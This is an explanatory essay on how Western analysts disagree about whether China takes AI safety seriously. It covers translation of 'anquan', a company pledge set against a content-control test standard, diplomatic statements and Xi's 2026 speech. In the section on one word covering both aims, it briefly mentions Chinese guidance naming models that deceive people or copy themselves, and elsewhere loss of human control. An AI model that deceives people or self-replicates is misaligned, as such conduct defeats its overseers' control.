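# How Western interpreters disagree on whether China takes AI safety seriously

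## Who interprets Chinese AI policy for English readers, and what are they judging?

Chinese ministries, standards committees and AI companies regularly publish documents about the risks of AI, most of them in Chinese. A small group of translators, academics and think-tank analysts explains these documents to English-language readers. These interpreters often read the same texts but disagree on whether the texts show real concern about severe harm from very capable AI systems.

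In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. The pledge mentions red-teaming, the practice of probing a model with questions meant to draw out dangerous answers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, took the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. Alex Colville disagreed in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to a Chinese government standard under which red-teaming means a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with political offences at the top of the list of risks. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to that standard. Singer and Colville differ on which other documents to read alongside the pledge, not on its wording.

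Whether China takes AI safety seriously matters in American politics. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, about half of all AI policy arguments in the United States end when someone answers a proposed duty or pause with "but China", meaning that China does not care about AI safety and will never slow down. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, described much the same reply in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and attributed it to "influential voices" who saw AI as a zero-sum contest.

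### AI safety, AI security and content control

Chinese AI policy is hard to interpret partly because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a phrase in a policy document can refer to quite different things.

AI safety here means preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of human control. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and colleagues argued that if a system improved itself until it far exceeded human ability, the result would be catastrophic unless people had prepared countermeasures. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the paper as an early sign of concern about AI safety among influential Chinese scientists.

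AI security means protecting AI systems, networks, data or the state against attack or disruption. For example, if someone hides a flaw in a model that anyone can download, the flaw can pass into every product that other companies build on it, even if the model is not especially powerful.

Content control means rules that keep AI output within the Chinese authorities' political and social limits. When Colville asked a Zhipu AI model about Taiwan's democratisation, it answered that no such process exists.

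The boundary of AI safety is less clear than the definitions suggest. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan put deepfakes outside AI safety, although they can do real damage. He said that the Chinese term, as senior scientists and recent policy documents use it, refers to systems that escape human control or cause harm on a very large scale. He regarded deepfakes as a compliance matter for the internet regulator. Colville's later article challenges this boundary by citing the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts the power of authoritarian regimes to manipulate information among the catastrophic risks of AI. If Hilton is right, strict content control is one of the dangers that AI safety ought to cover, and a reader who treats it as a separate subject has already accepted a narrower definition.

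### The interpreters

Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, works mainly by translating Chinese articles, think-tank papers and blog posts for his free, reader-supported *ChinAI Newsletter*, which comes out roughly once a week. He bets that on many questions the people with the most insight are Chinese people writing in Chinese. His university faculty profile, *Jeffrey Ding*, lists policymakers, scholars and journalists among the subscribers. In a project like this, much of the interpretation lies in choosing what to translate.

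Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford University and editor-in-chief of DigiChina, which has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. The Ford Foundation is DigiChina's main funder. From 2012 to 2017, Webster was responsible for a series of Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese) at Yale Law School, according to Stanford CISAC's *Graham Webster*.

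Rogier Creemers, an assistant professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands, studies Chinese digital policy through its laws and regulations. He has a doctorate in law and co-founded DigiChina. The Dutch research council has funded one of his projects, on AI and law in China, and the Dutch foreign ministry has funded another, on China and global cybersecurity, according to Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers*.

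Sheehan is a senior fellow at Carnegie and co-directs its China AI Initiative, which combines Chinese-language documents with fieldwork and data. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and has worked almost entirely on Chinese AI since 2017. In Differentiated Understanding's podcast interview *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies* (2026), he described sessions he convenes in which American and Chinese policy specialists rank the risks of AI and then discuss the results. In early 2024 the Chinese participants ranked effects on jobs sixth out of seven; about a year later some of the same people told him that thinking in China had changed a great deal. A reader of published documents might have noticed that shift later, or not at all. But the method depends on access, and Sheehan also advocates an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries compare notes on safety without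 having to trust each other.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, writes mainly for American policymakers. Its staff translate Chinese laws, standards and funding notices and publish long reports on Chinese research and industry. Its founding grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded a good deal of AI safety research.

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in Berlin, serves European officials and companies, and much of its technology work is about industrial policy. Beijing sanctioned MERICS in March 2021, which gives the institute a grievance and makes fieldwork in China harder for its staff.

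ChinaTalk publishes a newsletter and a podcast. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, studied economics at Peking University and worked at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet", though its team said it was a media outfit and not a think tank in an undated grant application, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*. In the same application, the team offered funders work on catastrophic risk and on American misconceptions about AI in China. Schneider is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to the center's page *Jordan Schneider*.

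ChinaTalk and DigiChina each publish many authors, who may disagree with one another. In 2025 ChinaTalk ran a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to build human-level AI. DigiChina gathers short comments from several scholars on a single event, as it did after the Chinese leadership's AI study session in April 2025. In Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster hoped that researchers of any ideology would use the translations. It is therefore usually a mistake to attribute a view to ChinaTalk or DigiChina rather than to the person who signed it, and the same is true of CSET and MERICS.

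The label "Western" fits Concordia AI least well, because it is a social enterprise in Beijing whose founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, graduated from the University of Hong Kong. The label suits its audience better. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and its annual report on the state of AI safety in the country are in English and explain Chinese developments largely to foreigners.

Concordia also takes part in the events its staff report on. In July 2026 it held a safety forum in Shanghai during the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering, with speakers such as the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan. It tests models through its own risk-monitoring platform. In 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated laboratory that publishes a large share of China's technical work on AI safety, wrote a framework for managing severe AI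 risks. This involvement gives Concordia's analysts knowledge that a reader in Washington or Berlin would struggle to get. It also gives them an interest in concluding that Chinese safety work is worth engaging with, and a report that offended Chinese officials would probably harm them more than it would harm a professor in Leiden.

These interpreters are also not independent of one another. The Carnegie Endowment (March 2025) published a commentary whose authors included Sheehan and Singer as well as Concordia's Tse and Ng. Similar conclusions from Carnegie and Concordia analysts therefore count as somewhat less than two separate findings.

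The China Media Project, where Colville worked, studies Chinese media and official language, so its researchers approach AI with experience in spotting censorship and propaganda. Colville interviewed Sheehan at length in September 2024. Ten months later, he named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as examples of people who believe Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. He thought this belief deserved caution. Colville has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, where he still works on Chinese AI (ASPI, *Alex Colville*).

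### Four kinds of evidence

Whether China takes AI safety seriously depends partly on which people or institutions "China" refers to. Sheehan describes a policy system in which top leaders set limits and scholars, officials and companies fill in the details within them. A professor's warning, a ministry's guidelines and a company's test results can therefore support different answers even if everyone is sincere.

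In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, an April 2026 conversation with the podcast host Grace Shao, Sheehan sorted the evidence by degree. The first degree is experts talking about a risk, the second is the risk appearing in government documents, and the third is action on it, through either binding regulation or a company's own research and testing.

Expert talk takes the least effort to produce, but it is worth counting because of how China makes policy. Sheehan observes that Chinese academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while Chinese executives have less ability to shape public debate than American ones. As a rough check on the quality of the talk, he distinguishes people who offer only a slogan about keeping humans in control from those who can explain how a particular regulatory mechanism would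 reduce a particular risk, which he takes as a sign that they have worked on the problem.

Official documents differ in authority. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan treated these as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily express the views of the Communist Party's leaders. A decision of the Party's Central Committee carries far more authority, though it may devote only one clause to AI safety. Texts such as the AI Safety Governance Framework rank between the two. The framework, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes risks and possible remedies and reached its third version in September 2026. China's international statements are also official documents, but China writes them partly for foreign governments.

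The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, issues most of its binding rules on AI. These rules require companies to register models, test them before release and label some AI-generated images. Because compliance costs companies money, the rules are harder to dismiss than speeches. But a rule is evidence of how seriously China takes AI safety only if it addresses severe harm, and the CAC's earliest AI regulations dealt with the spread of content online.

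Company practice is closest to the AI systems themselves and is the hardest to observe; Sheehan called it "quite opaque". Outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish and on tests by other bodies, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. A company that publishes no safety report might have run no tests, or might have kept the results private.

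An invented case shows how much the choice among these can matter. Suppose two prominent professors in China warn that advanced models could escape human control. A standards committee then publishes voluntary guidance advising developers to test for this. No regulation requires the test, and a leading company, Northlake, releases its strongest model without publishing any test results.

One reader gives most weight to the professors and the guidance. This reader thinks the concern is real and expects it to reach the rules, because ideas in China often move from advisers into documents and only later into regulation. A second reader looks at the missing regulation and Northlake's silence, and concludes that nobody has yet given anything up or accepted a delay for the sake of safety. The two readers agree on the events but disagree about how often such guidance becomes a rule, which they could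 find out by waiting a few years.

If the regulator instead made a test compulsory, with nine in ten questions on political content and the rest on weapons, the first reader would see a binding safety rule that could be expanded, while the second would see censorship with a few extra questions. Waiting would do little to resolve this, because they disagree about whether the rule is about safety or censorship.

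## Does "anquan" mean safety or security?

The word before *anquan* usually determines its translation. *Guojia anquan* is national security, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *shipin anquan* is food safety. English speakers tend to say "security" when someone might attack and "safety" when something might go wrong, and translators follow that habit. "AI *anquan*" is harder to translate because people worry about both attacks on AI systems and accidents with them, and English has a separate phrase for each.

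The German word *Sicherheit*, like *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter by linguists, treats the English, German and Chinese words as similar but different concepts. So the ambiguity alone doesn't show that Chinese officials are hiding something. But the Chinese state uses the word unusually broadly. Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms for European readers, cites the National Security Law of 2015, which defines state security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its territory, the people's welfare and economic development, among other interests.

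The same question came up years earlier in cybersecurity, where Creemers argues that the Chinese conception differs from the Western one and grew out of China's own political and economic circumstances. According to Creemers (2022), in *China's Cybersecurity Regime*, the 2016 Cybersecurity Law and the national strategy of that year treat cybersecurity as a "full-spectrum challenge". That challenge extends to ideas. For example, when Hillary Clinton campaigned for an open internet as US Secretary of State, Chinese officials took it as a challenge to the country's "ideological security" (Creemers 2021, *Common destiny in cyberspace*).

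Creemers does not appear to have published a view on how to translate *anquan* in AI policy, but his work is relevant because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and inherited this broad idea of its job. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Annelotte van Beek write in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025) that Xi Jinping, in a 2018 speech on AI, used *anquan* in a sense that includes national security as well as the proper working of the technology.

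### How the translators choose

Sheehan writes "safety/security" where a use is ambiguous and picks one word where the context seems clear to him. Ding used the same double form to translate the title of a CAICT report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hacking tools built on open-source models, low-quality AI posts flooding a news platform, and "value alignment lapses", in which a system's aims diverge from human values. Either English word alone would misdescribe part of that list. But the double form leaves the choice to readers, who usually know less Chinese than the translator.

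In DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), Webster and Caroline Meinhardt interpreted *anquan* by its context. They wrote that it clearly means AI safety in discussions of the international AI safety summits or the institutes that grew out of them, but added that Chinese policy thinking about AI security is older than this usage. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. A Chinese official who uses the term may therefore be drawing on that earlier work, even when foreigners are discussing loss of control.

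CSET translates "anquan" as "safety" or "security" depending on the content of each document. Its hardest case has been TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document on what companies should check before offering a chatbot to the public. CSET chose "safety" for the title, although TC260's own English title uses "security". CSET explains in a translator's note that the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, which is the usual English sense of "safety", and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

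Most others kept "security". In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise followed the official title "for simplicity", but granted that some of the listed risks are closer to safety. Singer and Sheehan's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment also uses "Basic Security Requirements", as does SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of foreign AI safety institutes, uses "Safety/Security".

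In April 2025 the document became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its full Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translates the first as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety". CSET published the draft of a companion standard as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), but six months later it called the final version "Security Specifications".

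CSET's reasoning is sound to a point, since a chatbot that volunteers a forbidden opinion about the Party has, in a sense, failed by accident. But much of the document is about content control, which neither "safety" nor "security" conveys. An English reader who sees "safety" in the title may expect tests of whether a model will help with weapons, while "security" may suggest protection against hackers.

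### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, a gathering held roughly every five years to set economic and social policy. Their decision contains one clause on AI *anquan*. The Party's official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

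The official translation makes safety the purpose of the oversight. In the literal translation, *anquan* only describes the kind of system, and a translator could almost as easily write "AI security supervision". The Party's own translators chose "safety", which is some evidence for that reading, though they were writing for foreigners.

Sheehan therefore looked at where the clause appears in the decision. It is in a large section on national security risks, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster prevention and relief. It follows clauses on food and drug safety and on monitoring biological risks. A different section briefly covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and he was confident that the clause was not about content.

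The clause's placement is strong evidence that it isn't about content control, because the drafters dealt with content elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the clause is about AI safety. The clause immediately follows a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, which suggests AI security. A failure of AI software in a power grid would also be a natural topic to list alongside disaster relief, and it need not involve a very capable model.

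Official commentaries over the following weeks supported different readings, and Sheehan himself called the picture mixed. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the risks that foreign researchers group under AI safety. A later opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, was closer to Sheehan's reading, as it warned of the potential risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology". The explainer is probably the better guide to what the drafters meant, since it accompanied the decision, but the article shows that at least some people able to publish in the Party's main newspaper connected the clause to frontier AI.

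Later plans partly support the argument from the clause's placement. Early in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that high-level government plans on public safety and emergencies had also referred to AI safety. If officials keep putting AI in emergency plans, its place in the 2024 decision was probably deliberate. Institutions were slower to follow. According to Singer and Sheehan in the Carnegie Endowment history, some observers had expected the clause to bring frontier AI safety work into government, but months passed without clear signs of a government-connected body for it.

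### The pledge and the standard

The companies' pledge of December 2024 poses the same problem, except that foreign companies had already made similar promises in English. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) bases its case for a "surprising consensus" on a comparison of the two texts. Both sets of companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for security. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

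Singer also found a gap between the two sets of commitments. The Seoul text is mainly about red lines, which are levels of dangerous capability that companies say their models should not pass. Companies also say what they will do if a model reaches one. The Chinese companies promise more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they mention open-source models. Singer suggested that red lines might look too restrictive to a government trying to revive its economy. That may well be the reason, but red lines are the part of the Seoul text most plainly about AI safety, so the two sides agree least on the commitments that would be the best evidence that "anquan" means safety here.

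Colville's reply, for the China Media Project, rests partly on timing. He interprets the pledge through a 2025 national standard that had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so he thinks the signatories knew what to expect when they promised to test for what the pledge's English version calls "AI safety and security". He also cites sample test questions, produced in part by an organisation that helped draft the standard. In these, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as extremism.

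An appendix to the State Administration for Market Regulation standard lists the 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
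| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy, reputation | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and developers can distribute the rest as they like. The minimum for discrimination is slightly higher than the one for core socialist values, a group that includes violence and pornography. Colville acknowledged that some of the risks match international standards, but a reader of his article could still conclude that the test bank must be mostly political.

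Other requirements support him better. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. They need no keywords for the other three groups of risks. Developers must also write at least 500 questions that the model has to refuse, and these need only cover the first two groups. They must write another 500 that the model must not refuse, including some on China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot silent on politics. The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with biological weapons.

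Colville also asked models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock answers about the government's efforts to protect ethnic traditions. Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. The answers are good evidence that content control reaches the finished models, but we can learn little from them about what the companies meant by red-teaming.

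The pledge came from CAICT and an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, while the standard came from TC260, which is under the CAC. Sheehan has noted that several parts of the Chinese state compete to lead on AI governance, so one agency's definition may not apply to another's document. Bit Wise, who examined a May 2024 draft of the standard, argued that its tests are not red-teaming because they never require anyone to try to trick the model. If that is right, the standard does not require the red-teaming that companies promised in the pledge.

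However, companies can ignore a pledge more easily than they can ignore the CAC. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company needs the CAC's approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the CAC runs its own tests. According to Bit Wise, provincial offices often demand more than the written minimum, and the technology company NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. Companies therefore have a strong reason to focus their testing on what the CAC requires.

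One of Singer's arguments also supports Colville's view. Singer expected the pledge to matter because the same industry alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules were largely about content. The precedent suggests that a pledge can become regulation, but also that the CAC may turn it into content control.

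Colville's claim about what companies have to do is better supported than his claim about what they meant. The second claim depends on the companies having used the CAC's vocabulary in a document written for another ministry, and he has not shown that they did.

### Can one word cover both aims?

Chinese officials have already used "anquan" to cover both aims. In a February 2024 document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no tests for them. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this passage, as Bit Wise pointed out. The official English title still included "basic security requirements", so a reader who followed only the titles would have missed the removal of the one passage about AI safety.

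By contrast, the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, kept the Party's concern with content and added more on weapons and human control, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. But Sheehan and Singer wrote that concern about political content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expected it to remain the higher priority.

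Sheehan's view is closer to Colville's than Colville's article suggests. Colville counted Sheehan among those who see Chinese and Western views converging, but Sheehan had included a warning. Senior leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Similarly, the CAC's first AI regulations required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but these were checks on online content. Anyone who counts every use of *anquan* in Chinese AI documents as a sign of concern about AI safety will include these cases.

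## Do China's diplomatic statements show concern about AI risk or a wish for influence?

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In this short list of principles, China called on the world to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and cooperating against misuse by terrorists.

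Much of the rest is about access and power. China wanted every country, whatever its size or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It objected to "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", a complaint largely about American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It also wanted respect for national sovereignty, and it wanted governments to discuss any new international body within the United Nations.

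In his August 2024 article, Sheehan focused on the line about human control. It echoed the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, and Sheehan thought that its reappearance under Xi's name made it a principle of the top leadership. Chinese officials had put the phrase in a domestic document two years before the British summit, which is some evidence that they didn't adopt it just to impress other governments.

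Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, examined the whole Initiative in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for ChinaTalk, and identified three Chinese priorities: access to AI, sovereignty and security. Huang took the security proposals seriously enough to recommend cooperation on them, but also gave a reason for distrust: in 2021 China had signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of China's own practices. Huang also noticed that the official English text said "security" where earlier Chinese statements had said "safety", and suggested that Beijing was turning to more practical concerns. The change in wording is weak evidence for this, since the translator may simply have chosen a different English word for *anquan*.

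In the LeidenAsiaCentre's April 2025 report, Qiao-Franco and van Beek put more weight on fear. The centre is affiliated with Creemers's university, but the report shouldn't count as his view. They argue that China's recent AI diplomacy makes most sense as a response to perceived threats, above all the chip controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have imposed since October 2022. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI in July 2024, less than four months after adopting an American-led one. The American text emphasised human rights, while the Chinese one called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" and help for poorer countries. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also note that China backed a new UN body on AI without specifying what the body would do, and they take this as a sign that Beijing was not ready for binding treaties.

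These three accounts are mostly compatible. Sheehan shows that the language about human control had risen through the system, and the other two explain why Beijing presented it abroad alongside demands for chips and equal treatment. China would benefit if other countries accepted those demands, but the line on human control left China free to decide what such control requires. The Initiative is therefore better evidence of what China wanted from others than of what it was prepared to do itself.

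### Bletchley Park

The British government invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite fierce opposition. China sent a group of academics led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. In the opening session, Wu spoke about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a larger voice, two goals that also appear together in the Initiative.

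China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to support an inclusive network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration placed no new requirements on governments, such as testing, restricting or reporting on models.

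Sheehan called attending and signing "significant markers but still not definitive evidence" that China's top leaders cared about AI safety. Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would write the rules for AI without them, so they had good reason to sign whether or not they shared the fears in the text.

Concordia AI was more positive in its May 2024 report on AI safety in China, treating the signing as proof that dialogue between China and the West could produce meaningful results. It counted the signing, China's joint statement with France and a planned dialogue with the United States together as a sign that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. Concordia had some stake in this conclusion, because its chief executive had attended the summit and given other participants an earlier edition of the report.

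Sheehan asked whether China's leaders had become worried, while Concordia mainly asked whether talking to them was worthwhile. A signature is weak evidence of worry but fairly good evidence that talking is worthwhile, because a government that wanted nothing to do with the subject could have stayed away. Concordia's word "convergence" makes the two questions hard to tell apart, since governments can agree on a text without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

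China's place in these meetings soon became less secure. It attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of AI safety institutes. China was not one of the network's ten members when it first met, in San Francisco that November, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

### An institute for meeting other institutes

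China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. It links eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. On its website, which was only in English, CnAISDA described its job as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes.

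Webster and Meinhardt, writing for DigiChina a few days before the launch, interpreted the new body as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions. They thought the lack of a Chinese institute had at least partly kept China out of important technical discussions. But they were cautious about explaining China's absence from San Francisco, for which observers had privately offered several reasons, including slow bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and Chinese officials' fear of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

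Four months later, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reached a similar view. After dozens of interviews, they judged that the government's main reason for backing the institute, CnAISDA, was probably to take part in global discussions. They could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget for it, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. In a later AI Frontiers essay, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same three called CnAISDA more of an "engagement platform" than the supervision system that the Third Plenum had promised.

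They had a higher opinion of the people involved, who seemed to them genuinely worried about catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". So one institution can reflect real concern among its founders and a wish for influence among the officials who approved it.

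The launch document supports the founders' account. It called for early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", a subject that was unfashionable by then. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control, and at the Paris summit the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". If the drafters had only wanted to fit in, they could have left out catastrophic risks. But Singer and his co-authors noted that the American retreat left an opening for any country that wanted to lead on the subject.

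The two language versions also differ a little. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English launch document calls for "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese one calls only for early warning. Both versions mention existential risk, so the drafters did not add that concern just for foreign readers, but the English proposal is slightly firmer.

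In July 2025 China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. Webster had just returned from the Shanghai conference where China presented the plan when he discussed it with Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. He contrasted the American language of winning a race with China's cooperative pitch about the United Nations, developing countries, infrastructure and data sharing. But he added that the plan didn't commit China to anything specific and that no other government had signed it. He suggested that China is attached to the UN because every country belongs to it and, in what he called a more hard-nosed explanation, because China has a veto in the Security Council.

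Webster also said that nothing in China's regulation seriously addressed existential risk. He doesn't see this as much of a failing, because he is agnostic about such risks and finds stories of a superintelligence taking over the world closer to science fiction. He suspected that both countries were paying reasonable attention to more concrete dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

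Several people in China had told him that they expected the serious dangers to appear first in American models, because those models were further ahead. This expectation could plausibly lead a government to sign declarations about severe risk while doing little about it. Officials may believe that the danger is real but that others will face it first. If so, their concern should grow as Chinese models catch up.

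### Xi names loss of control

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the official English text of the speech, makes safety the second of four main points. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. In the same paragraph he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American controls. Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

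Most of the specific promises were about development. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years and said China would give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He also celebrated the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

Several specialists interpreted the speech in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum published soon afterwards. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS thought Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) was new and important. He had used it in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI specifically. She distinguished it from the familiar term "controllable", whose meaning ranges from political control to a preference for domestic technology.

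Even so, Arcesati doubted that the speech showed worry about alignment (keeping a system's aims in line with people's). The best evidence she found for such worry was the word "inherent", which might refer to flaws in a model's own design. As evidence against it, she cited an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal. In the essay, human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI, which is a broader concern than a model disobeying its developers.

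Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gave more weight to where the risks appeared in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention safety last or in a brief list, she wrote, and Xi had now given it more attention twice within days. She called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", and her explanation largely fits the remarks Webster heard in 2025. In her account, officials thought the dangers of the most capable models were distant while Chinese models lagged. As Chinese models approached the frontier, the dangers looked nearer, and China also had more to gain from showing foreign customers and governments that it understood the dangers. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

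Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China interpreted the speech as guidance for regulators. She expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. She also thought Xi would keep supporting open models for now, because they could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A government could want both safety and influence, so Xi's concern could still be sincere under her interpretation. Hers is also the easiest of the three to check, because observers can see whether the rules appear.

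No one from Concordia contributed to the forum, so its 2024 comments on Bletchley should not stand in for a view of this speech.

Arcesati is right that the speech does not show worry about alignment in the technical sense, but that may be too much to expect of a ceremonial address. A leader can fear that people will lose control of AI without a theory of how it would happen. There is also some evidence that Xi was not speaking only for foreigners. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Singer and colleagues had cited it as a sign that regulation might follow. Xi's Shanghai list was nearly the same, so Party officials had heard most of it fifteen months before the foreign guests did. However, the Party publishes these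 summaries knowing that foreigners read them.

### The talks with the United States

China has been less eager to discuss AI safety with Washington than its speeches might suggest. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, discussed this in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He said Beijing was unreceptive when the Biden administration first tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, partly because it was angry about export controls. By his account, Beijing changed its mind after realising that the subject had little downside and that the world expected the two powers to lead.

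The Trump administration had also dismissed AI safety at first. Gewirtz thought it changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capabilities had alarmed officials. In the same conversation, Sheehan said the American side seemed to be pushing the topic, though he had no inside information. He said the Chinese government considered AI safety an issue to think through but had not decided on a position. He expected little from a hotline and preferred technical exchanges on how to test models.

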